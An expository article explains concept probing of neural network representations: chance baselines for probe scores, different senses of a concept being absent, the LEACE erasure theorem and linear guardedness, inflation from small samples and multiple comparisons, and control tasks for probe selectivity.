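# Concept probes when the concept is absent from the latent space

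## Probes, latent spaces and what it means for a concept to be absent

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to find out whether a network's internal state encodes a concept, such as the tense of a sentence, the gender of a tweet's author or the presence of a snake in a photograph. Many of them, including Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, take a probe's success at telling examples of the concept from unrelated examples as evidence that the network has learned the concept.

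A probe can score better than chance on a concept that is absent from the latent space if the representation contains something else that correlates with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept with equal numbers of each answer, chance is 50% accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) reports in an appendix that accuracy rose above 50% under these conditions.

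### A network that detects contradictions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes a new one. The vector a layer computes for an input is that input's representation at that layer, and the representations of the network's inputs make up the layer's latent space. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights until the last layer can compute the right answer from these vectors, and whatever else the vectors encode is a by-product.

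For example, one of the networks that Kumar and colleagues studied takes a pair of English sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and its main task is to predict whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. They took the pairs from MultiNLI, a public collection that labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and merged entailment and neutral into "no contradiction".

The probed concept is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Suppose the premise is "The committee met on Tuesday". The hypothesis "The committee never met" contradicts it and contains a negation word. "The committee has yet to hold its first meeting" also contradicts it, but contains no negation word. "Nobody stopped the committee from meeting on Tuesday" contains a negation word but follows from the premise. Negation and contradiction are therefore different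 properties, but they tend to occur together in MultiNLI. A network can do fairly well on the main task by detecting words like "never" instead of comparing the two sentences, which is why it is useful to know whether the network encodes negation.

The network is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that Kumar and colleagues trained further on the contradiction task. It condenses each sentence pair into one vector of several hundred numbers, and a single linear layer turns this vector into the prediction. The probe takes the same vector as input.

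### Training and testing a probe

Probing starts after the network's training ends. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs every sentence pair through the network, and stores each vector *h* with the pair's concept label, negation or no negation. Kumar and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs and used 8,000 of the vectors to train the probe and 2,000 to test it.

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the vector. It computes a score

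*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

which means that it multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*. The function 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the score into a probability that the hypothesis contains a negation word, and the probe answers "negation" when the probability exceeds one half. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise the average cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Some researchers put a hidden layer between the vector and the answer, so that the probe can also pick up nonlinear patterns. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, for instance, used one with 200 units.

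Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the probe labels correctly. *Conditional probing* (2021) formally defines the method with one dataset for estimating the probe's parameters and another for evaluating it. Accuracy on the training pairs would mean little, because a probe with several hundred weights can fit chance patterns in them that do not recur in new pairs.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe, the probe's dataset, the network and the network's training data, not only on the representation. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low, which cannot be determined from the number alone. If nine hypotheses in ten lacked a negation word, a "probe" that ignored the vector and always answered "no negation" would score 90%.

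### From accuracy to presence, and from failure to absence

There is a good argument for taking high probe accuracy to mean that the concept is present. Suppose the vectors had the same distribution whether or not the hypothesis contained a negation word. The vectors would then carry no information about the label, so no probe, however complex, could on average do better on new pairs than always guessing the more common label. If a probe reliably beats that baseline on held-out data, the vectors and the label must therefore be statistically related.

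The argument does not establish where the relation comes from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that succeeds by picking up word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

The inference from low accuracy to absence is much weaker, though researchers have often made it. Belinkov collects several examples, including one from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues drew the same conclusion in 2017 but added in parentheses that the property might be present in a form that was not useful. This qualification matters because a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with this training data, did not find the concept. Barez and colleagues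 now list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence of absence because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

The snake example shows that a layer can carry information about a concept even when a linear probe detects the concept poorly. Konz and colleagues trained linear probes at several depths of an image classifier, with equal numbers of snake and non-snake images. Accuracy rose with depth, and they concluded that the snake concept does not appear to be present in very early layers. But the deeper layers receive the image only through the early ones, so the information the deeper probes used must have passed through the early layers in some form.

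*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation in the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain the information that identifies an object, but the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder could extract it. Konz and colleagues are right if "present" means that a linear probe can extract the information, but wrong if it means that the information is there at all. Much of the disagreement over probing results is likewise about what "present" means, so it helps to separate four meanings of "absent".

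### Four senses of "absent"

Kumar and colleagues are concerned with *causal absence*. They define a concept-causal feature as a coordinate of the representation whose value changes when the concept changes and the input changes accordingly. The concept is causally absent if no coordinate meets this definition.

The definition is clear but awkward to apply. Deleting "never" from "The committee never met" removes both the negation and the contradiction, so a coordinate that tracks contradiction would also move. Rewriting the sentence as "The committee has yet to hold its first meeting" is a fairer test because it drops the negation word and keeps the contradiction, but it also changes several other words. Kumar and colleagues concede that for most concepts nobody knows the correct change to make to the input. They therefore also built artificial sentences and used sentence length as the concept,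 because they could change the length at will by adding the filler word "pad".

A second meaning is *statistical independence*, where the vectors have the same distribution for both values of the concept label. Equivalently, the mutual information between the label *z* and the vector *h* is zero. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. It equals *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *h*), the entropy of the label minus the entropy that remains once the vector is known. Under independence, no probe of any kind can beat a constant prediction on new data, except by luck.

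A concept can be causally absent from a representation that is still statistically dependent on it. Suppose 50 of 100 sentence pairs are contradictions, and a negation word appears in 40 of the contradictions and 10 of the other pairs. The representation is a single number, 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. Rewriting "never met" in a contradiction as "has yet to hold its first meeting" removes the negation word but leaves the number at 1, so nothing in the representation is concept-causal. Yet because negation is more common in contradictions, a probe that answers "negation" whenever the number is 1 is right on 80 of the 100 pairs, while a constant answer is right on 50.

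Conversely, a representation can be concept-causal even when a probe cannot detect the concept from it. Suppose negation and contradiction each occur in half of the pairs, independently of each other. Let the representation *u* be +1 when both are present or both are missing, and −1 when only one is present. Adding a negation word while holding the contradiction fixed always flips *u*, so *u* is concept-causal. But *u* is +1 equally often with and without negation, so a probe given only *u* cannot predict negation better than chance. This example requires exactly balanced and independent labels, which are rare in real text, but it shows that neither sense implies the other.

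*Linear absence* is a weaker condition than independence. The 2023 paper *LEACE* introduces a concept-removal method of the same name and uses a condition called linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction for any convex loss function, including cross-entropy. This condition holds exactly when the average vector is the same with the concept as without it.

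Adding a second number *c* to the representation above, +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise, shows how much information about negation can survive under that condition. The average of (*u*, *c*) is (0, 0) both with and without negation. Given enough data, a linear probe trained on cross-entropy ends up with zero weights and the same output for every pair. But a hypothesis contains a negation word exactly when *u* and *c* have the same sign, so a probe that can multiply the two numbers is right every time.

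A linear probe can also fail on a representation that is linear in its underlying factors. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that this can happen if the network packs more factors into a vector than the vector has dimensions and their directions overlap.

The last sense is *disuse*, where the concept makes no difference to what the network outputs. For example, one coordinate of the vector might record negation perfectly while the final layer gives it zero weight. A probe would reach 100% accuracy, but overwriting the coordinate would not change any verdict.

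Something close to this happens in trained networks. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on MultiNLI pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. Probes still recovered tense from the resulting representations with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for always guessing the same tense.

Whether a concept should count as absent when a model carries information about it but doesn't use it depends on how one defines "represent". Baker and colleagues find that some researchers apply the word to any internal state that carries information about something, some also require a usable format, and others require that the system actually use the state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) belongs with the strictest group. It requires nonzero mutual information, and also that the system can exploit the information,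 that exploiting it enables the relevant behaviour, and that the state plays a part in the mechanism.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether any of those further conditions hold. Testing whether the network uses the information requires altering the representation and checking whether the output changes. Even then, an unchanged output can mislead, because a redundant copy of the information elsewhere in the network may have preserved the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues observe.

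### Why removal needs a reference value

These distinctions matter in practice for concept removal, also called erasure, which edits a representation so that a probe can no longer predict the concept from it. *LEACE* gives two purposes for erasure: fairness, such as preventing a classifier from using gender or race, and interpretability, where researchers delete a concept and observe how the network's behaviour changes. The usual check is to train a probe on the edited vectors, but interpreting its score requires knowing what score a successful removal would produce.

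Kumar and colleagues define success as removing the concept-causal features while keeping the main-task features intact. The single contradiction number in the 100-pair example fully meets that standard, even though probe accuracy is 80%. An engineer who expected 50% would keep deleting, but the only feature left to delete is the one the network needs for its main task.

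## A newly trained probe with no signal predicts the base rate

The simplest reference value is the score of a probe trained on vectors that are statistically independent of the concept. With enough data, such a probe learns to ignore the vectors and predicts the same probability for every input: the concept's base rate, or the share of examples that have the concept.

### Why the best output is a constant

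Let *z* be 1 when the hypothesis contains a negation word and 0 when it does not, and let π be the base rate, the probability that *z* = 1. Suppose the probe gives negation the probability *q* whenever it receives a particular vector. Under independence, a share π of the pairs with that vector contain a negation word, just as in the data as a whole. The probe's expected cross-entropy on those pairs is therefore

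−π log *q* − (1 − π) log(1 − *q*).

The derivative with respect to *q* is −π/*q* + (1 − π)/(1 − *q*), which equals zero only at *q* = π. The expression is convex, so this is its minimum. The calculation is the same for every vector, so the best probe outputs π everywhere, and its loss is the entropy of the label. If one hypothesis in ten contains a negation word, the average loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.325 for an output of 0.1 and 0.362 for an output of 0.2.

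A linear probe reaches this solution when all its weights are zero and its constant *b* is log(π/(1 − π)). This constant is 0 for a balanced concept and about −2.20 for a concept with a base rate of 10%. If some numbers in the vector duplicate others, nonzero weights can cancel and give the same constant score. Checking whether the outputs vary is therefore safer than checking whether the weights are zero.

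### The chance level depends on the metric

The table gives this constant probe's scores for a balanced concept and for one present in 10% of examples. In each case, the base rate is the same in the training and test data.

| Metric | 50/50 concept | 90/10 concept |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 nats (1 bit) | 0.325 nats (0.469 bits) |

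In the 90/10 case, outputting 0.1 for every pair amounts to always answering "no negation", which is right 90% of the time. The chance level is therefore 90%, not the 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) expected from answering at random with a 10% chance of "negation".

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on examples with the concept and the accuracy on examples without it. A probe that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50% at any base rate.

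AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it, counting ties as half. If all scores are equal, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of removing sensitive attributes from image embeddings, uses AUROC partly for this reason. Any score that is independent of the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5, however rare the concept is.

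The chance level of cross-entropy depends on the concept's base rate. A loss of 0.325 means that the probe has learned nothing about a 90/10 concept, but the same loss on a balanced concept would be less than half the chance level.

Accuracy can also be exactly at chance when the probe has learned something. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentence pairs contain a negation word, and the representation is a single yes-or-no feature. Of the 500 pairs with the feature, 90 contain a negation word. Of the 500 without it, 10 do. The best probe outputs 0.18 when the feature is present and 0.02 when it is absent. Neither exceeds one half, so the probe never predicts negation. Its accuracy is still 90% and its balanced accuracy still 50%, but its AUROC is 0.72 and its cross-entropy has fallen from 0.325 to 0.285.

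The probe learns the base rate of its training data. If a researcher trains a signal-free probe on 90/10 data and tests it on balanced data, accuracy is 50% but cross-entropy is 1.204, much worse than the 0.693 from a constant prediction of 0.5. Weighting the two classes equally during training has a similar effect because it moves the probe's constant output to 0.5. The probe's answers then depend on how the software breaks ties or on tiny fluctuations around 0.5, so its accuracy on 90/10 test data could be anywhere between 10% and 90%. Balanced accuracy is the better measure for a probe trained this way.

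### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the comparison with a constant predictor into a general measure. They define the V-information from the vector *h* to the label *z* as

*I*_V(*h* → *z*) = *H*_V(*z*) − *H*_V(*z* | *h*).

V is a predictive family, the set of probes the researcher allows, such as all linear probes. *H*_V(*z* | *h*) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in the family can achieve when it receives the vector. *H*_V(*z*) is the lowest that any can achieve without the vector, which for ordinary probes is the entropy of the label. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the V-information is 0.325 − 0.285 = 0.040 nats.

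The definition requires that the probe family include probes that ignore their input. For any prediction that some probe in the family can make, the family must also contain a probe that makes this prediction for every input. Linear probes and neural networks meet the requirement because their weights can be set to zero. *Conditional probing* zeroes the rows of the first weight matrix that correspond to the ignored input. Without the requirement, giving a probe more information could make its best prediction worse. Xu and colleagues prove that, for any family that meets the requirement, V-information is never negative and is zero when the vector and the label are independent.

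V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, and it can be much lower when V is a smaller family. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in an opponent's cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from them.

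Decrypting the messages adds no mutual information, because the data processing inequality rules that out for any computation on them. But decryption does increase the V-information for an ordinary reader. Layers of a neural network can likewise make information easier to use, as in the snake example.

A V-information of zero therefore means only that no probe in V can predict the concept better than the base rate does. For linear probes, the exact conditions for this are known.

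### The LEACE theorem

Independence makes a constant the best output for every kind of probe. For linear probes, equal class means are enough, as the previous section mentioned. The full theorem in *LEACE* covers concepts with any number of classes and makes four conditions equivalent:

- The average vector is the same in every class.
- Every number in the vector has zero covariance with every class indicator, which is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else.
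- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class.

The link between means and covariance is one line of algebra. For a yes-or-no concept, the covariance between a number *h*ᵢ and the label is

Cov(*h*ᵢ, *z*) = E[*h*ᵢ*z*] − E[*h*ᵢ]E[*z*] = π(E[*h*ᵢ | *z* = 1] − E[*h*ᵢ]).

Since π is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when the examples with the concept have the same average *h*ᵢ as the whole dataset. The examples without the concept must then have that average too. The last condition in the list follows just as directly, because the average of a linear score is the score of the average vector.

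If all classes have the same average vector, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The examples of one class all have the same label, so a linear predictor's loss on them is a convex function of its score. Their average loss is therefore at least the loss at their average score. Because the predictor is linear, this average score is the score of the class's average vector, so it is the same for every class. The predictor's expected loss is then at least that of a constant predictor that always gives this score, and hence at least that of the best constant.

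*LEACE* proves the converse using only cross-entropy loss. The best constant predictor under this loss, which the paper calls the trivial predictor, gives class *j* the score log P(*Z* = *j*). To turn scores into probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates them and divides each result by the total, so these scores become the class frequencies P(*Z* = *j*). For the 90/10 concept, the two scores are −0.105 and −2.303. Their difference, 2.20, is the size of the constant *b* in the one-score version of the probe.

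If the trivial predictor is optimal, then no small change to the weights can reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to each weight must be zero. In the yes-or-no case, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, or π − *z*. The derivative with respect to the weights is therefore the average of (π − *z*)*h*, which works out as

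π(E[*h*] − E[*h* | *z* = 1]).

This is minus the covariance from before, and it is zero only if the class means are equal. If they differed, moving the weights slightly in the direction of the difference would lower the loss.

The theorem implies that if the best logistic probe is constant, the class means are equal, so no linear predictor can beat a constant under any other convex loss either.

### How LEACE equalises the means

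The theorem also tells an engineer what a linear removal method has to do. A method that multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant achieves linear guardedness exactly when the matrix maps the covariance between vector and label to zero. Many matrices do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

*r*(*h*) = *h* − **W**⁺**PW**(*h* − μ).

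Here μ is the mean vector. The matrix **W** whitens the data by rescaling and mixing the components so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. **P** projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, and **W**⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of each vector that accounts for the covariance with the concept.

For a yes-or-no concept there is at most one such direction. If δ is the difference between the two class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, assumed invertible, the formula reduces to

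*r*(*h*) = *h* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Inserting the two class means for *h* shows that both end up at the same point.

A small example, close to one in an appendix of *LEACE*, shows why whitening helps. Let the first number in each two-number vector, *a*, be +1 or −1 at random, regardless of the label. Let the second be *a* + 1 with the concept and *a* − 1 without it, with the two classes equally common. The class means differ only in the second number. Setting that number to zero removes the difference but changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to replace the second with *a*, which keeps the part unrelated to the concept and changes the vectors by an average squared distance of only 1.

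Real representations behave much as the theorem predicts. *LEACE* reports an experiment using vectors that BERT, a pretrained language model, produced from short biographies, with the person's gender as the concept. Newly trained logistic probes for gender fell to chance accuracy after LEACE erasure, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

A second experiment used part of speech, with 18 classes, as the concept and compared LEACE with INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and probes were still more accurate than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. That is the maximum for 18 classes, because the class means' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero and so span at most 17 dimensions.

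The means are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the method. On new examples, sampling noise can leave a small difference.

### Equal means do not make every threshold useless

The theorem covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose the representation is a single number. In class 0 it is −1 or +1 equally often. In class 1 it is −3 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise. Both classes have mean 0, so a logistic probe fitted to balanced classes outputs 0.5 for every input.

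But the rule "positive means class 1" is right for 75% of class 1 and 50% of class 0, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%. Ranking by the number itself also separates the classes better than chance. A random member of class 1 has a higher value than a random member of class 0 with probability 0.375 (+1 against −1), and the two tie with probability 0.375 (+1 against +1). Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625.

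The examples at −3 keep logistic regression from finding this rule. A probe with weight 0.5 and *b* = 0 follows the rule and gets 62.5% accuracy, but it gives the class-1 examples at −3 only an 18% probability of belonging to class 1. The high loss on these examples raises its average cross-entropy to 0.753, compared with 0.693 for the constant.

He and colleagues point out that when the class means are equal, a probe trained to the optimum with a strictly convex loss, such as cross-entropy, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its training data, though other linear scores can still be informative under AUROC. This result doesn't cover the hinge loss used by support vector machines, which is convex but not strictly so. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − *s*) for an example of class 1 with score *s* and max(0, 1 + *s*) for an example of class 0. In the example above, a weight of 0.2 gives an average hinge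 loss of exactly 1, the same as the best constant. Training could stop at either solution, so the result could be either 50% or 62.5%.

The gap can be much larger. Let class 1 take the value +1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the rest, and let class 0 take −1 in 99% of cases and +99 in the rest. Both means are again 0 and the fitted logistic probe is again constant, although the sign of the value identifies the class 99% of the time. Outliers this extreme are artificial, but they show that the theorem alone puts no useful limit on the accuracy of a linear rule.

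*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) therefore adds a definition based on accuracy, under which a representation is guarded if no linear classifier's accuracy exceeds the share of the most common label by more than a small margin ε. The motivating example is a probe that gives the correct label a probability barely above one half. If that probability is always 0.51, the probe is always right, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, close to the chance level of 0.693.

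This motivating example is weaker than the one with outliers. Scaling up all the weights of an always-correct linear probe by the same large factor leaves its answers unchanged and drives its loss towards zero, so the low-confidence probe would not be the best in its family. In the outlier example, the best logistic probe does no better than a constant.

The accuracy-based definition limits how much a linear classifier's later decisions can depend on the concept. Suppose half the examples have the concept and no linear classifier predicts it with more than 50% + ε accuracy. Then the rate at which any yes-or-no linear classifier outputs "yes" differs by at most 2ε between examples with and without the concept. In the 62.5% example, ε must be at least 0.125, and the rule's "yes" rates of 75% and 50% differ by 0.25, which is twice that minimum.

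### Classifiers with several classes

Linear guardedness concerns probes that receive the vector directly. Ravfogel and colleagues studied whether someone could instead infer a yes-or-no concept from the labels that a main-task classifier assigns to the vectors. They start by assuming log-linear guardedness, which means that the V-information is below a small ε when V contains the log-linear models (logistic regression and its softmax version).

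If the main task has two classes, its predicted labels provably leak no more than the vectors do. A probe that receives only a yes-or-no prediction can copy it, reverse it or ignore it. Each amounts to applying a linear threshold to the original vector, which a probe on the vector could also do.

The proof assumes simplified probes that can output only two fixed probabilities, and this assumption matters. In the example with the value −3, an ordinary logistic probe does no better than chance when trained on the number. Suppose a main-task classifier answers "yes" to positive numbers, so that 60% of the "yes" answers and one third of the "no" answers belong to class 1. A logistic probe trained on the answers alone has an expected loss of 0.659, which is 0.034 below chance.

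With more than two classes, the leak can be complete. In the previous section's example, where *u* and *c* having the same sign means negation, the data form four equally common clusters, one in each quadrant. Ravfogel and colleagues use the same arrangement to defeat the guard.

The example uses a four-class softmax classifier whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants: α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). For an input at (1, 1), the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the classifier gives the correct quadrant a probability of 99.5%. A second linear classifier that receives only the predicted quadrant can then classify every input correctly by outputting "negation" for the two quadrants where the two coordinates have the same sign.

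Both classifiers are linear, but choosing the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step between them. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the construction to any representation that linear boundaries can divide into regions that each contain a single concept value.

They also tested it on BERT vectors of short biographies. They removed gender with RLACE, a method that trains a probe and a projection against each other, until the accuracy of log-linear probes was at most 2% above the majority share. Then they trained pairs of classifiers to recover gender, with the second classifier predicting it from the label the first one chose. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender almost completely.

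These labels did not correspond to professions, because they were chosen during training only to reveal gender. Ravfogel and colleagues measured far less leakage from classifiers trained to tell two professions apart. The experiment therefore shows how much a multiclass classifier can leak in the worst case. It also limits where the base rate is the right reference value. After linear removal, a linear probe trained on the vectors should score at chance, but one trained on a multiclass classifier's labels may score above chance.

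### Measuring the distance from chance

Because chance levels vary, researchers often report how far a probe's score lies from chance. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), a paper on nonlinear concept erasure, subtracts the majority share from the accuracy of a newly trained probe. In its language-model experiments, a concept counts as at chance if the difference is no more than 0.5 percentage points in either direction, or 12 of the 2,400 test examples. To choose between versions of an edit, it uses the absolute difference. Otherwise, an edit that left the probe five points below the majority share would look better than one that left it exactly at chance.

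The range of this measure shrinks as the concept becomes less balanced. A perfect probe is 50 points above the majority share on a 50/50 concept but only 10 points above it on a 90/10 concept. Suppose a probe detects half of the negations and wrongly reports a negation in 2% of the other pairs. Its accuracy is 24 points above the majority share if half of the pairs contain negation and 3.2 points above it if a tenth do.

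Another convention, 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, avoids this problem. It equals the share of concept examples that the probe labels "yes" minus the share of other examples that it labels "yes", so it is 0 for any constant answer and 1 for a perfect probe. The probe just described scores 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 at either base rate. On balanced data this score is twice the accuracy difference, so the 62.5% rule scores 0.25, compared with an accuracy difference of 12.5 points.

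A third measure uses loss. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, score a concept by the loss of the best constant predictor minus the loss of the fitted probe. With cross-entropy, this difference estimates V-information. They optionally divide it by the constant predictor's loss to express it as a share of the original uncertainty and compare concepts with different base rates. For the probe in the example with 1,000 pairs, which never answers "negation", both accuracy-based measures are zero, but the normalised loss difference is 12%.

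## Small samples and flexible probes move the score away from chance

A signal-free probe outputs exactly the base rate only if it has unlimited training data. In a finite training set, some numbers in the vector correlate with the label by luck. Training gives these numbers nonzero weights, so the probe's answers vary from one input to the next. Its measured accuracy then depends on how many of those answers happen to be right.

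### Noise from a finite test set

Suppose the concept is balanced and the vectors are independent of it. Each answer on held-out data is then right with probability one half, like a coin toss. In general, if a probe's true accuracy is *p*, the accuracy measured on *n* independent test examples has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for 200 test examples and 0.5 points for 10,000. About 95% of probes with no signal to detect would therefore score between 43% and 57% on the smaller test set, and between 49% and 51% on the larger one.

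*Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of EEG recordings, uses the binomial distribution to set significance thresholds. With 200 examples from two classes, accuracy must exceed 56% to be significant at the 5% level, 58% at the 1% level and 61% at the 0.1% level.

These figures are a best case because they assume independent test examples and leave out random variation in training. Brain-imaging researchers have studied this problem because they often have very little data. They usually rely on cross-validation, which splits the data into parts (folds) and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared the resulting accuracies with the accuracy on new data. For about 100 examples, the binomial formula gives error bars of ±7 points, but the errors on real brain images were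 around ±10 points. The median sample size among 642 published studies was 89.

The gap arises partly because examples from the same person or recording session resemble each other, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent ones. Sentences from the same document can have the same effect on a language probe.

### The best of many probes

Researchers usually train more than one probe. With a 12-layer network, they might probe every layer and report the best score. If 12 signal-free probes make independent errors on 200 test examples, the best will score 55.8% on average. With 100 probes, that average rises to 58.9%. If each probe has a 5% chance of passing a significance threshold, the chance that at least one of the 12 passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

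Varoquaux demonstrated the effect with brain recordings of a person looking at faces and places. Varoquaux inverted the labels in every other session, which brought the expected accuracy to 50%, and then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score rose to 57% with six sessions and to 71% with four.

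*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some points in its brain appeared to predict the social situation in the photographs, because the analysis tested many points without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper produces the same artefact in a BERT with random weights by correlating components of each layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences.

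The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 layers, each probe would have to pass at 0.4% instead of 5%. Another solution is to choose the layer using one part of the held-out data and report the probe's accuracy on the rest.

### How many labels a linear probe can memorise

If the training vectors have *d* numbers each, a linear probe can fit any labels on up to *d* + 1 of them, provided they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on).

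We can see why by appending a 1 to each vector, which turns the probe's constant *b* into one more weight. The *d* + 1 extended vectors form a square matrix, which is invertible because the original vectors are in general position. Some set of weights therefore gives every positive example a score of exactly +1 and every negative example a score of exactly −1. The standard version of BERT produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a probe could reach 100% training accuracy on 769 sentences even if a researcher labeled them by tossing a coin.

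A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of labellings that a linear boundary can fit when there are more than *d* + 1 points. At 2(*d* + 1) points, which is 1,538 in the BERT example, it can fit exactly half of all possible labellings. At 8,000 points, the size of Kumar and colleagues' training set, a perfect fit to random labels is practically impossible. A least-squares probe would still get about 63% of its training labels right, because each example's own label moves its fitted score slightly toward that label.

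Testing on held-out data normally reveals this kind of memorisation, but test examples are sometimes related to the training examples. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can reuse anything it has memorised about them.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can learn random labels. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word has. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and applied it to every occurrence, so "love" might be tagged as an adverb throughout. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and using the tag learned for it in training. They defined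 selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They also tested probes that predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. The control version again picks a rule at random for each distinct word, which then always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. For pairs of words, the bilinear probe in the table is the counterpart of a linear probe.

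| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

A probe with one large hidden layer predicted 92.8% of the tags in the control task correctly, even though those tags have nothing to do with grammar. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could also do well on the real task by recognising words, even if the representation contained no information about their grammatical role in the sentence.

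Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task but made memorisation much harder. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it lowered the selectivity of the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers.

Barez and colleagues interpret low selectivity as leaving the source of a probe's accuracy undetermined. Even with a selectivity of 4.5, the probe might have used a genuine part-of-speech feature instead of memorising, so more than 4.5 points of its accuracy could come from grammar.

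*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a more basic objection to the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the task simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for any word it has not seen. This makes the task a poor imitation of language, though it is also why the task isolates memorisation so cleanly.

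*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method trains a prompt to make the language model itself produce the tag. The method scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. That small gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

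Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. I think the representation matters because random tags are not independent of the vectors once the researcher has drawn them. Anyone who can identify a word from its vector can look up its tag. A control task therefore measures how easily a particular probe can recover word identity from a particular representation.

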